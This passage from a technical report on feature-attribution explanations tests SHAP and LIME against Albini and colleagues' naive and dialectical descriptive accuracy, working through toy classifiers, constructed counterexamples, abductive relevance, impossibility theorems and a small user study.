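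$$x'(X_i)\neq x(X_i),\qquad x'(X_j)=x(X_j)\ \text{for all } j\neq i,\qquad P(C=\omega\mid x')\neq P(C=\omega\mid x)$$

To test a listed feature, we change its value, keep the rest of the input fixed, and run the classifier again. If no other value of that feature changes the probability of ω, the feature doesn't belong on the list. A bipolar explanation passes if every feature in either of its two sets passes this test.

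The condition is lenient in two ways. First, a feature needs only one alternative value that would change the predicted probability. Suppose a blood value can be low, normal or high, and a patient's is high. If only a low value would change her predicted risk, an explanation that cites her high value still passes, even though lowering it to normal would leave the prediction unchanged. Second, any change in the probability counts, however small, even if the label stays the same. Counterfactual explanations differ on this second point because they name a change that would lead to a different classification.

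### The toy input

For the toy classifier, each feature has only one alternative value, so four extra runs are enough to test whether each one makes a difference. The output to explain is e = + for the all-plus input.

| Change to the input | P(e = +) |
|---|---|
| none | .60 |
| s becomes − | 1 |
| d becomes − | .60 |
| h becomes − | .60 |
| n becomes − | 0 |

An explanation that lists only s and n passes. SHAP's and LIME's explanations for this input both fail because they also list d and h (+.026 and −.051 in SHAP's).

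Albini and colleagues mention only d as a counterexample, but h is an equally good one, and its SHAP value is twice as large. They also give the unchanged probability as 1 in the text, where their table has .60. This slip doesn't affect their argument, because the probability stays the same either way.

The two features fail for slightly different reasons. Changing d has no effect even on the first stage of the chain, where P(c = +) stays at .60. Changing h raises P(c = +) from .60 to 1, but c was already +, and the second classifier receives only the value of c. So h makes no difference to e, even though h affects c and c affects e.

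The relational version of the definition captures this by requiring, for a stated pair (V, W), that setting V to some other value changes the probability of W's current value. The pairs (h, c) and (c, e) pass, while (h, e) fails. For this input, it is therefore accurate to say that the healthy housing market bears on the drop in confidence, but not that it bears on the external event, even though the second statement seems to follow from the first.

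### How other inputs get into a SHAP value

SHAP includes the naive test as one of the eight comparisons it averages to calculate d's value. In the last comparison, s, h and n are already known and only d is left to learn. If features have two values and both occur in the background, this comparison is zero exactly when changing the feature alone makes no difference. It is zero for d, but its weight in the average is only 1/4. The other comparisons involve inputs that differ from the original in further features, and some of these comparisons are not zero. With m features, the naive comparison has a weight of 1/m, or 1/20 in a model with twenty features.

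The sixteen toy inputs form eight pairs that differ only in d. In the two pairs where h and n are both −, P(e = +) changes by .60 or .65. SHAP averages these differences into the explanation of an input where h and n are both +. There are also two such pairs for h, where n is − and d is +.

How much they contribute depends on the background. If every feature takes the value − with probability q, independently of the others, the toy table gives d a SHAP value of

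$$\varphi_d=q^3\,(.20+.0125\,q)$$

With q = .5 this is .026, as before. With q = .1 it is .0002, which would be too small to see in a bar chart but is positive, so the conversion to signed sets still puts d among the reasons for e = +.

The error can occur only when features interact. If a model's output is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, then with interventional filling a feature's SHAP value is its own term minus the average of that term over the background. This value can differ from zero only if some other value of the feature would give a different term, and switching to that value alone would change the output. So SHAP satisfies naive accuracy on additive models. The same holds for a naive Bayes classifier with two classes and no probabilities of 0 or 1, where each feature multiplies the odds by its own factor and therefore matters either for every input or for none.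 *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) similarly finds the Shapley value conceptually limited for non-additive models, even when the features are independent and the dispute about filling does not arise.

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) gives an example of the same averaging in a different setting, where the Shapley value measures how useful features are for predicting an outcome. X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome, with random noise added at each step. X₁ and X₂ add nothing once X₃ is known, but their Shapley values are 2/6 and 5/6, compared with 11/6 for X₃, because X₂ is useful whenever it is added before X₃, and X₁ whenever it is added before both X₂ and X₃. Zheng and Raskutti propose taking the minimum contribution instead of the average, which gives X₁ and X₂ zero. The minimum would also give d zero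 in the toy classifier. It would not help with h, whose contributions are negative and as low as −.156, because the paper's argument assumes that no contribution is negative.

Interventional SHAP has a guarantee against crediting irrelevant features, but it is narrower than naive accuracy. Sundararajan and Najmi stated it as an axiom called Dummy: a feature must receive zero if changing it never changes the output, whatever values the other features have. The axiom does not apply to d, because changing d changes the output when h and n are both −.

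Conditional filling does not provide even the narrow guarantee. In the earlier variant where s always equals n in the background, conditional SHAP gave s a value of +.10 for c, although the first stage never uses s. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes the same failure for a linear model of diabetes that ignores seven of its ten variables. Conditional filling can give the ignored variables substantial attributions, while a version that replaces unknown features with fixed baseline values gives them zero. According to *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), the choice of filling depends on whether the attributions should reflect a particular model's behaviour or the correlations in the data. Descriptive accuracy concerns the model's behaviour, which is an argument for interventional filling.

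### LIME's kernel width

Albini and colleagues proved that LIME does not guarantee naive accuracy either. They added spurious features to trained classifiers and showed that LIME gave those features a role. The toy classifier would also have shown this, and it lets us trace the size of LIME's error to one setting, the kernel width ν.

At any width, as at the default one, LIME's weights act as if each feature kept its original value with a probability p and switched otherwise. The width determines p:

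$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-1/2\nu^2)}$$

A very large width gives p = .5, and a very small one brings p close to 1. For the toy input, the coefficients of d and h are

$$\beta_d=(1-p)^2(.65-.05p),\qquad \beta_h=-p(1-p)(.65-.05p)$$

The factor (1 − p)² is the probability that h and n have both switched, which must happen for d to matter. The factor in the second bracket stays between .60 and .625, so the coefficient of d is very nearly proportional to (1 − p)². For h to matter, n has to switch while d stays at +, which has probability p(1 − p).

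| Width ν | p | s | d | h | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | .50 | −.381 | +.156 | −.156 | +.469 |
| 1.5 (default) | .56 | −.383 | +.123 | −.154 | +.469 |
| 1 | .62 | −.386 | +.088 | −.145 | +.473 |
| 0.5 | .88 | −.395 | +.009 | −.064 | +.542 |
| limit at 0 | 1 | −.40 | 0 | 0 | +.60 |

The last row contains the exact effects of the four single changes. Narrowing the kernel therefore brings LIME closer to naive accuracy, quickly for d and more slowly for h. But at every width above zero, d stays positive and h stays negative.

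A user cannot simply choose a tiny width either. At ν = 0.25, an altered input with one changed feature has a weight of about .0003. With 5,000 samples, the altered inputs together carry so little weight that the ridge penalty, negligible at the default width, shrinks every coefficient to about a tenth of its value. The coefficient of n, for example, falls from .60 to about .06. The explanation is more local, but there is too little weighted data to estimate it.

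### Three meanings of "irrelevant"

Whether it is wrong to list d depends on what counts as irrelevant. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) collect the definitions in use, which concern statistical association, predictive value, causal effect and the behaviour of the prediction function. They think a method should be judged against the definition that fits the question, rather than against a single definition for all purposes. Three notions of irrelevance bear on naive accuracy, all of them about the prediction function.

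In the strictest sense, a feature is irrelevant if the function never uses it. Raskutti and colleagues call this the global functional null, which holds for feature j when there is a function g of the other features such that f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) for every input x. The Dummy axiom is based on this sense of irrelevance, and by this definition d and h are relevant.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives another definition, based on logic. A set of features guarantees a prediction if keeping those features at their input values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. Such a set is an abductive explanation if removing any feature from it would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

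For the toy input, suppose that an explanation must guarantee the predicted probability of .60. Only inputs with s = + and c = + have this probability, and n = + guarantees c = +, so the only abductive explanation is {s, n}, and d and h are irrelevant. If an explanation must guarantee only the label e = +, then {n} is enough, because in this classifier e always has the same value as c. So s is relevant to the probability but not to the label.

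Under naive accuracy, a feature is irrelevant if changing it alone never alters the output at this input. A feature passes this test exactly when it is in every abductive explanation, provided that both definitions refer to the same output. If changing feature i alone can alter the output, fixing all the other features does not guarantee the output, so every set of features that does guarantee it must contain i. If changing i alone never alters the output, fixing the other features guarantees it, so some subset of them is an abductive explanation. Létoffé and colleagues count a feature as relevant if it is in at least one abductive explanation.

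| Feature | Used by the function somewhere | In some abductive explanation | Matters when changed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| s and n in the toy input | yes | yes | yes |
| x₁ and x₂ in "x₁ OR x₂", both true | yes | yes | no |
| d and h in the toy input | yes | no | no |
| a feature the function ignores | no | no | no |

Interventional SHAP is certain to give zero only in the last row. The dispute about d concerns the third row, where naive accuracy and abductive explanations agree with each other but not with SHAP. Naive accuracy and abductive explanations disagree in the second row, which is the hard case for naive accuracy.

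A common shortcut for continuous features is to call a feature irrelevant if the slope of the output with respect to that feature is zero at the input. Raskutti and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a classifier of handwritten digits. For the images of the digit 0 that the classifier recognised with the greatest confidence, the slopes were close to zero for all pixels because the output was already near its maximum. Larger changes to a pixel may still matter. The naive test allows any alternative value, so a zero slope alone would not make a feature count as irrelevant.

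### When the only relevant feature scores zero

In the toy classifier, SHAP gives irrelevant features small values and relevant features large ones. A series of papers since 2023 has constructed models where this order breaks down. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) has a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature receives the largest value of all. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists several ways in which SHAP values can disagree with relevance, including these four:

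- I1: an irrelevant feature has a value other than zero.
- I2: an irrelevant feature has a larger absolute value than a relevant one.
- I3: a relevant feature has a value of zero.
- I4: I1 and I3 occur together.

The toy classifier exhibits only I1, but Létoffé and colleagues give an example of I4. Their model has two features with values 0 and 1, a third with values 0, 1 and 2, and four classes, 0, 1, 4 and 7. The output is class 1 whenever feature 1 is 1, and otherwise the other two features select class 0, 4 or 7. For the input (1, 1, 2), the output is class 1 and the only abductive explanation is {feature 1}.

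With all twelve inputs equally likely, the SHAP values are 0 for feature 1, .083 for feature 2 and −.5 for feature 3. Feature 1 gets its zero by cancellation:

| Already known | Weight | Average output without feature 1 | With feature 1 | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 | 17/12 | 1 | −5/36 |
| feature 2 | 1/6 | 5/3 | 1 | −4/36 |
| feature 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | +3/36 |
| features 2 and 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | +6/36 |

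The SHAP explanation, converted to signed sets, lists features 2 and 3, which both fail the naive test. It omits feature 1, which would pass.

The example as it stands is no evidence against SHAP as Albini and colleagues use it, because the calculation averages class names as if they were quantities. An "average output" of 17/12 means nothing if 0, 1, 4 and 7 stand for, say, four diagnoses, and renaming the classes would change every SHAP value. People who apply SHAP to a classifier normally explain the probability of one class. Here that probability is 1 when feature 1 is 1 and 0 otherwise, so SHAP would correctly give feature 1 a value of +.5 and the other features zero.

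Létoffé and colleagues reply with regression models, whose outputs are real quantities. The simplest has two features with values 0 and 1. If feature 1 is 1, the output is 1. If feature 1 is 0, the output is −0.5 when feature 2 is 0 and 1.5 when feature 2 is 1. For the input (1, 1), changing feature 2 alone leaves the output at 1, and changing feature 1 alone raises it to 1.5. Yet SHAP gives feature 1 a value of 0 and feature 2 a value of 0.25. Learning feature 1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and learning it second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, so these two changes cancel.

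In case discrete outputs seem artificial, they add a model with real-valued features, where the values are 0 and .5. They then adjust it so that the output is continuous and changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input.

For classifiers, *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) answers the objection more directly than regression does. It proves that for every even number of features from four upwards, there are true-or-false functions with an input that exhibits I4. Their output of 0 or 1 can be read as the probability of class 1, so there are no arbitrary class names to average. The toy classifier already exhibits I1.

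These examples show that such failures can occur, but the models were built to produce them. *The Explanation Game* (2025) states that the output values in its tree were chosen so that two features would score zero and two others would not. Constructed examples are enough to show that SHAP has no guarantee, but they don't show how often trained models behave this way. Létoffé and colleagues also argue that the most significant conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP should be reassessed. That claim needs evidence about the models in those publications, which constructed examples cannot provide.

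### Two sufficient reasons

Two features are enough to create a hard case for naive accuracy. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if x₁ or x₂ is true, and both are true. Changing x₁ alone leaves the output at 1 because x₂ is still true, and changing x₂ alone leaves it at 1 because x₁ is still true. Both features fail the naive test, so no explanation that names either one can pass.

The other methods all credit both features. With a uniform background, the expected output is .75 when nothing is known and 1 as soon as either feature is known. Each feature contributes .25 if it is revealed first and nothing if it is revealed second, so its SHAP value is the average, .125. LIME gives each a coefficient of 1 − p, which is about .39 at the default width. There are two abductive explanations, {x₁} and {x₂}, so each feature is relevant, though neither is in both. Zheng and Raskutti propose taking the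 minimum contribution instead of the average, which gives both features zero, as naive accuracy requires.

Philosophers of causation call this overdetermination. Naive accuracy applies the "but for" test to features. Under this test, an event is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. If two fires reach a house at the same moment, and either alone would have burned it down, the test implies that neither fire is a cause, which few people accept.

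Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation relaxes the test. Roughly, an event can count as a cause if the outcome depends on it when certain other facts are held at suitable values. In the original version, these can differ from the actual values. If x₂ is held at false, the output depends on x₁, so x₁ counts as a cause. A later revision by Halpern instead treats x₁ as part of a joint cause.

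The definition has to limit which settings of the other facts are allowed. Without limits, d would again count as making a difference for the toy input, since e depends on d once h and n are held at −. SHAP in effect has no such limits, because it averages over every setting in the background.

How serious the problem is depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose a lender's classifier refuses anyone with a low income and anyone with a short credit history, and an applicant has both. If she is told that her credit history counted against her, she may lengthen it and be refused again. The naive test prevents that mistake by excluding both features, since changing either one alone would not change the decision. But if she wants to know why the lender refused her, an explanation that names no features is useless, and it would still name neither ground if one of them were unlawful.

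Exact ties of this kind arise naturally in decision trees, rule lists, and chains that pass on a value without its probability. They are less likely in classifiers whose probability responds at least slightly to every feature. In those classifiers, removing one of two strong reasons might lower the probability from .99 to .97, and both features would pass the test because any change in probability counts.

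Abductive relevance handles both examples well, since it admits x₁ and x₂ and excludes d and h. It takes more computation than the naive test, which runs the classifier once for each alternative value of each feature, because abductive explanations involve a search over sets of features. Létoffé and colleagues report that finding one is fast for several families of classifiers and computationally hard for others. Counting them is harder still, and *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on database queries, says that counting the abductive explanations of each size is probably intractable for almost any interesting class of classifiers.

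### The empty explanation

The definition of naive accuracy begins "for every feature in F", so an explanation with an empty F satisfies it automatically. A method that always returned an empty list would therefore pass for every classifier and every input.

Naive accuracy also allows an explanation to omit any feature, because it only requires that the features named make a difference. For the toy input, an explanation that mentions only s is naively accurate, even though n is the only feature whose change would turn e from + to −. In the four-class example, SHAP's inclusion of features 2 and 3 would count against it, but its omission of feature 1 would not.

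Albini and colleagues contrast this with Sensitivity, an axiom that Sundararajan and co-authors proposed for neural networks. One half of the axiom works in the opposite direction, requiring that if an input and a baseline differ in a single feature and have different predictions, that feature receives a nonzero attribution. Applied to every single-feature change, this would require an explanation to list all the features that naive accuracy allows. Albini and colleagues leave combining the two perspectives to future work. Imposing both conditions would fix the list completely. It would contain s and n for the toy input and would still be empty for the OR classifier.

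Naive accuracy does not penalize leaving features out, so a shortened explanation can never do worse than the full one. SHAP's explanation for the toy input passes once it is cut down to the strongest feature on each side, but only because d and h happen to have the smallest values. In the two-feature regression model, the feature that makes no difference is the strongest, so an explanation cut down to one entry would keep it.

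## Dialectical descriptive accuracy: does each feature push the way its sign says?

An explanation can name only features that matter and still mislead people about the direction of their effects. Suppose a classifier predicts that a patient is at high risk, and the explanation lists her high blood value as a reason, even though that value lowers her predicted risk. The explanation passes the naive test because the value affects the prediction, but dialectical descriptive accuracy rules it out.

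The notion applies to bipolar explanations ⟨F₊, F₋, C, x⟩, which sort features into positive and negative reasons. Let ω again be the resulting value of class C for the input x. Albini and colleagues count such an explanation as dialectically accurate if, for every feature Xᵢ in either set and every input x′ that differs from x in Xᵢ alone,

$$X_i\in F_+\;\Rightarrow\;P(C=\omega\mid x)>P(C=\omega\mid x')$$

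$$X_i\in F_-\;\Rightarrow\;P(C=\omega\mid x)<P(C=\omega\mid x')$$

Dialectical descriptive accuracy requires every alternative value of a feature to change the probability in the same direction, whereas naive accuracy requires only one alternative that changes it. With the rest of the input fixed, a positive reason's current value must therefore give this output a strictly higher probability than any alternative would, and a negative reason's value must give it a strictly lower one.

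For the all-plus input of the toy classifier, switching n lowers the probability of e = +, so n can only be a positive reason for e = +. Switching s raises that probability, so s can only be a negative reason. SHAP and LIME both get these two signs right, and fail only because they also give signs to d and h.

### Why dialectical accuracy implies naive accuracy

The proof relies on the strict inequality, which means that switching any feature in a dialectically accurate explanation to any other value it can have changes the probability of ω. Naive accuracy requires only one such change.

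The strict inequalities matter because, if the definition used ≥ and ≤, a feature with no effect could go in either set. The proof also assumes that each feature has at least two possible values, since a feature with only one would meet the dialectical condition trivially and fail the naive one.

A naively accurate explanation isn't always dialectically accurate. Suppose a patient has a high blood value, and her predicted risk would change if the value were low but not if it were normal. An explanation that names the high value is naively accurate but can't be dialectically accurate.

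The relational version applies the same test to pairs of variables. In the toy classifier, (n, c) and (c, e) are positive, and (h, c) and (s, e) are negative. Multiplying the signs along a path would wrongly make h a reason against e, because h does not affect e for this input.

"Positive" and "negative" can mean different things in different explanation methods. Some contrastive explanations list "pertinent positives", features whose presence matters to the output, and "pertinent negatives", features whose absence matters. Albini and colleagues point out that because both support the output, treating pertinent negatives as negative reasons would violate dialectical accuracy, while treating both kinds as positive reasons might satisfy it.

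### A value in the middle

The examples and derivations in this part and the next two are original to this report.

Suppose a feature can be low, medium or high, and the probability of class ω is .3, .5 or .7 respectively. Three other classes share the remaining probability equally, so the classifier predicts ω in every case. High is a positive reason for ω and low is a negative one, but medium is neither, because switching to low would reduce the probability of ω and switching to high would increase it. An accurate explanation of a medium case therefore has to leave the feature out, even though either switch would change the probability by .2.

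SHAP gives medium a value of 0 only if the background happens to make it so. If the classifier has only this feature, its SHAP value is the actual output minus the average output over the background. When the three values are equally common, the average is .5 and medium gets 0. If 50% of the background cases are low, 30% medium and 20% high, the average is .44 and medium gets +.06. If most cases were high, medium would get a negative value. LIME compares medium with the other two values combined, and gives it a coefficient of +.086 for the same 50/30/20 split.

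The definition is also awkward for numerical features. Albini and colleagues define dialectical descriptive accuracy for discrete variables, so a numerical feature must first be divided into bins. If the output rises steadily with the feature, only the lowest and highest bins can get a sign. Using ten equally full bins instead of four raises the share of cases with no sign for that feature from 50% to 80%, even if the classifier stays the same.

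Weakening "every" to "some" would not help, because medium would then qualify as both a positive and a negative reason. Requiring the inequality to hold on average over the alternatives would give most values a sign, but someone would have to choose how to weight the alternatives. That amounts to choosing a background distribution, and the SHAP value of medium changed sign because of that choice.

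### A wrong sign from two binary features

In the toy classifier, SHAP's only errors were signs for features that deserved none. Two binary features are enough for an outright reversal. Let the probability of ω be as follows, with (1, 1) as the input to explain:

| | Feature 2 = 1 | Feature 2 = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 = 1 | .6 | .1 |
| Feature 1 = 0 | .5 | .9 |

Switching feature 1 to 0 lowers the probability from .6 to .5, so feature 1 is a positive reason. With a uniform background, SHAP computes its value from two comparisons, each with weight ½:

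- With nothing else known, the average output is .525. Learning that feature 1 is 1 lowers it to .35, a difference of −.175.
- With feature 2 already known, the average output is .55. Learning that feature 1 is 1 raises it to .6, a difference of +.05.

The average of the two is −.0625, so SHAP lists feature 1 as a reason against ω. A user who switched feature 1 to 0 to make ω more likely would instead make it less likely.

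The wrong sign comes from inputs in which feature 2 is 0. There, feature 1 has the opposite effect, and a much stronger one (−.8 instead of +.1). How much these inputs count depends on the background. If the features are independent, feature 1 is 1 in a share q of the background and feature 2 is 1 in a share r, the SHAP value of feature 1 is

$$\varphi_1=\tfrac12(1-q)(.9r-.7)$$

So the sign is correct only if r is above 7/9. Two analysts explaining the same output of the same classifier could give the feature opposite signs if they took their backgrounds from different populations.

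An unweighted LIME fit does worse. Its coefficient for feature 1 is the average output where the feature is 1 minus the average where it is 0, or .35 − .70 = −.35. With the default kernel width for two features, the coefficient is −.25. It turns positive only when the width falls below about .49, less than half the default.

### Naive Bayes

Reversals of this kind cannot happen in a naive Bayes classifier with two classes. Let r(a) be the likelihood ratio of a feature value a, meaning its frequency in class ω divided by its frequency in the other class, and suppose no frequency is 0. Each feature multiplies the odds of ω by the ratio for its value, so switching a feature from a to b multiplies the odds by r(b)/r(a), whatever values the other features have. The probability of ω rises and falls with the odds, so the switch lowers it exactly when r(b) is less than r(a).

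It follows that a value is a positive reason only if its likelihood ratio is higher than that of every other value of the feature, and a negative reason only if it is lower than all the others. Every value in between gets no sign. Whether a ratio is above or below 1 is irrelevant, which leads to an odd result for a feature like this one, in a classifier with equally common classes and no other features:

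| Value | Frequency in ω | Frequency in the other class | Ratio | P(ω) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | .2 | .7 | 0.29 | .22 |
| medium | .4 | .2 | 2 | .67 |
| high | .4 | .1 | 4 | .80 |

Medium is twice as common in ω as in the other class, so a statistician who learned that the value was medium would count it as evidence for ω and raise her probability of ω from .50 to .67. SHAP, with a background that matches these frequencies, gives medium +.17. Under dialectical accuracy, though, medium can't have any sign, because a high value would have been stronger evidence for ω.

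When all features are binary, the disagreement disappears. A feature's two ratios average to 1 when weighted by the frequencies in the other class, so unless both equal 1, one is above 1 and the other below. The value that counts as evidence for ω is then also the better of the two. SHAP's signs are correct in this setting if the background features are independent. To see why, suppose that the feature has the value a in the input and b otherwise. When it joins a coalition S, the difference it makes under interventional filling is

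$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\mathbf 1\{X_i=b\}\bigl(f(x_S,a,X_R)-f(x_S,b,X_R)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where R contains the remaining features, and the indicator 1{Xᵢ = b} is 1 for background cases with the value b and 0 for the rest. In naive Bayes, the inner difference has the same sign for every setting of the other features. So all the differences that SHAP averages have that sign, and the SHAP value has it too, as long as b occurs in the background. LIME's coefficient is also a weighted average of such differences, so apart from sampling error its sign is correct as well.

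This argument does not use independence, so interventional SHAP gets the signs right even when the features are correlated. Extending the result to conditional filling does require independence. Suppose one feature has a ratio of .9 at the value 1 and 1.1 at 0, and another has a ratio of 5 at 1 and .56 at 0. Suppose also that the two features always have the same value in the background, and that 0 and 1 are equally common. For the input (1, 1), conditional SHAP gives each feature +.11, although switching the first one to 0 would raise the probability of ω from .82 to .85.

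Much the same reasoning applies to binary features in other classifiers. If a feature never pushes in opposite directions in different contexts, interventional SHAP cannot reverse its sign. It can still give a sign to a feature that has no effect at the input being explained, as it did with d and h. Features with more than two values can also cause violations, and Albini and colleagues found some even in trained naive Bayes classifiers.

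### The same attribution, opposite effects

A user who sees −.0625 cannot tell from the other numbers whether to trust the sign, because a second classifier can have exactly the same SHAP explanation.

| Input | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | .6 | .6 |
| (0, 1) | .5 | .725 |
| (1, 0) | .1 | .325 |
| (0, 0) | .9 | .45 |

For the input (1, 1), both classifiers have an output of .6, an average output of .525, and SHAP values of −.0625 and +.1375. Switching feature 1 to 0 lowers the first classifier's output and raises the second's.

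In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that this problem is general for continuous features. Their theorems cover every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the background, which for SHAP is local accuracy. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate terms for each feature, it gives each feature the attribution it would get if its own term were the whole model. Both properties hold for SHAP and for Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the input.

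Suppose two models, A and B, each have one feature, which ranges from 0 to 1 with a uniform background. A's output rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak of .9 at .6, then falls in a straight line back to 0. B is the mirror image, with its peak at .4. Both models have an average output of .45 and output .75 at the input .5, so any complete method gives the feature an attribution of +.30 in both. Yet a small increase from .5 raises A's output and lowers B's. Changing the curves far from .5 could also change either model's attribution without affecting its behaviour near .5.

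The theorems assume that the feature varies continuously around the input and that the background includes some values outside the small neighbourhood in which the user wants to know the effect of a change. They also assume that, for any behaviour within the neighbourhood, the class of possible models contains models that behave this way there and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods do identify a linear model correctly.

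Bilodeau and colleagues then treat the user as someone who conducts a statistical test. She has two hypotheses about how the output depends on the feature near the input, for example that it rises and that it falls, and has to choose between them on the basis of the attributions. Specificity is the chance that she keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that she rejects it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case among all models that fit the hypothesis. The main theorem states that for any complete and linear method and any decision rule,

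$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip already achieves the limit of .5 for both. The same limit applies when a user wants to know whether to increase or decrease a feature, or whether the feature matters at all.

"No better than random guessing" describes what can be guaranteed in the worst case. The models a company trains may be nothing like that case, so the result does not mean that half of all SHAP signs are wrong. Restrictions on the model can also make the signs reliable, as they are for naive Bayes with binary features. The proofs do not cover binary features, though Bilodeau and colleagues state that the proofs would extend to discrete features with more than a few values.

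One of their results does give a rate for random models of the form axⁿ − x, where a has a standard normal distribution. They report that the attribution and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs with a probability between .25 and .5. For example, if n = 2 and the background has a mean of 0 and an average x² of .6, the attribution is .4a − 1, which is positive if a is above 2.5. The slope is 2a − 1, which is positive if a is above .5. The signs disagree when a is between .5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time. As printed, the result does not restrict the mean of the background, but it should, because with a mean of .75 and the same average x², the signs disagree only 4% of the time.

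*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), a later paper on attributions for groups of features, presents its own impossibility result. It describes the models in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorems as complex functions with many linear pieces, and claims to show that attributions fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. This somewhat overstates the difference, since two linear pieces outside the neighbourhood are enough for the earlier proofs.

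### Tests on trained networks

Trained networks might have some regularity that makes attributions more informative than the theorems suggest. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data (such as credit approvals and the age of abalone) and three of images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded whether the output was higher on average above the original value or below it. Then they checked whether the attribution predicted which side was higher, taking an attribution above some threshold as a prediction of "above". They tried 40 thresholds.

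SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. On tabular data, LIME and two methods based on the model's slope at the input sometimes did much better. On images, every method was near chance.

The decision rule explains at least part of SHAP's poor result. Suppose a linear model lowers the probability of approval by .1 for each missed payment, and the average applicant has missed two. An applicant with none gets a SHAP value of +.2, which is correct in that her clean record helps her. But under the rule, the plus sign means that missing more payments would raise her probability of approval. In a linear model, the sign of a SHAP value matches the direction of the slope only for values above the average, so the rule would be right about half of the time. As expected, Integrated Gradients did better in these tests when its baseline was each feature's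 minimum rather than its mean, because no value lies below the minimum.

The experiments therefore show that "positive means more is better" is an unreliable way to read SHAP, but they don't measure violations of dialectical accuracy. For example, zero is the best possible number of missed payments, so SHAP's plus sign for it is dialectically accurate even though it counts as an error under the rule.

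The better results for LIME also don't apply to the way most people use it. Bilodeau and colleagues drew the altered inputs from a narrow distribution around the original, while the standard software draws them from the whole range of the training data and gives distant ones considerable weight.

They recommend that anyone who needs to know the effect of a change make the change and run the model again. This can take many runs when several continuous features may change together. In one of their examples, with ten features, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect over 90% of models that respond to a small change. Checking the sign of one discrete feature takes only one run for each alternative value.

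### A sign as a comparison with an average

A defender of SHAP can reply that these tests check for something the method was never meant to measure. SHAP divides the difference between the actual output and an average output among the features. A minus sign means that learning the feature's value lowered the expected output on average. In the example with two binary features, −.0625 is the correct value for that average change. The sign would be wrong only if it were read as predicting what would happen if the feature changed.

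The defence is strong when an explanation is meant to convey evidence. If a doctor asks why the predicted risk is above average, "the medium blood value" may be a good answer even if a high value would have raised the risk further. Dialectical accuracy rules out that answer, so the definition seems too strict in such cases.

The defence is weaker when there are several features. Someone who knows that SHAP compares her with an average will probably imagine an average over people who match her on every other feature. For the input (1, 1), that means keeping feature 2 at 1 and averaging over feature 1, which gives .55. Her output of .6 is higher, so feature 1 counts in her favour on this reading too. SHAP's minus sign comes from the comparison in which feature 2 is unknown, so to interpret it correctly she would have to know that SHAP also compares her with people who differ from her in feature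 2.

A data scientist who chose the background and is looking for faults in her own model should know this, but expertise does not guarantee it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 *Nature* study of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and co-authors, which concluded that Shapley values close to zero "correspond to eligibility criteria that had no effect" on patients' survival. A value near zero can also arise when large effects cancel. They also cite work that uses SHAP or Integrated Gradients to decide which features to adjust to make outcomes fairer. That means treating an attribution as a prediction about the effect of changing a feature.

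A loan applicant who receives three reasons in a letter is in a much worse position, because the letter does not mention the background that SHAP values are measured against, and she will probably read it for advice on what to do differently. A lender who knows this cannot excuse a wrong sign by citing the technical definition of a SHAP value. The lender could either state the comparison in the letter or rerun the classifier to check the signs.

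### How people read a plus sign

Albini and colleagues argue that dialectical accuracy fits the way people understand reasons. They mention Altruist, a tool whose developers similarly assume that users expect the output to move in a consistent direction when they change a feature. Altruist compares the expected changes with the actual ones and flags the attributions for which they don't match. Albini and colleagues ran a small user study to test their own claim.

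They recruited 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Only 40 passed the attention checks, which used simple questions about information on the screen and timers to catch people who were rushing. The study used a naive Bayes classifier, trained on the Shuttle dataset, that recommends a control mode based on six features, including wind strength, sky condition and the size of the altimeter error.

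Each participant answered six questions, each showing a graph with green arrows marked + for positive reasons and red arrows marked − for negative ones. Albini and colleagues had designed the method that produced the graphs to satisfy their definitions. Participants saw the predicted probability, for example .979 for "automatic", and said whether they expected it to increase, decrease or stay the same if another arrow was added. They could also answer that they didn't know.

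The answers were "predominantly in line" with the hypothesis that a green arrow means an increase and a red one a decrease. Participants who answered more of the six questions the same way were more likely to agree with this hypothesis. Albini and colleagues report that all results differed significantly from random answers (p far below .001). They assumed that random answers would match the hypothesis half the time, a demanding standard for a question with four options.

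Unsurprisingly, participants read a green plus sign as an increase, but the study did not test the harder question of what they thought the increase was relative to. They judged the effect of adding a reason to the graph, while dialectical accuracy concerns the effect of changing a feature's value. Adding a reason resembles learning a previously unknown feature, which is how SHAP calculates its numbers. Participants would have given the same answers whether they understood signs as comparisons with an average or as predictions about a change.

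The participants did not see any SHAP or LIME explanations and did not have to make a decision based on what they saw. A study could separate the two readings by showing people the SHAP explanation for the input (1, 1), which gives feature 1 a minus sign, and asking what would happen to the probability if feature 1 changed to 0. People who expect an increase are reading the sign as a prediction about a change, and they would be wrong for that classifier.

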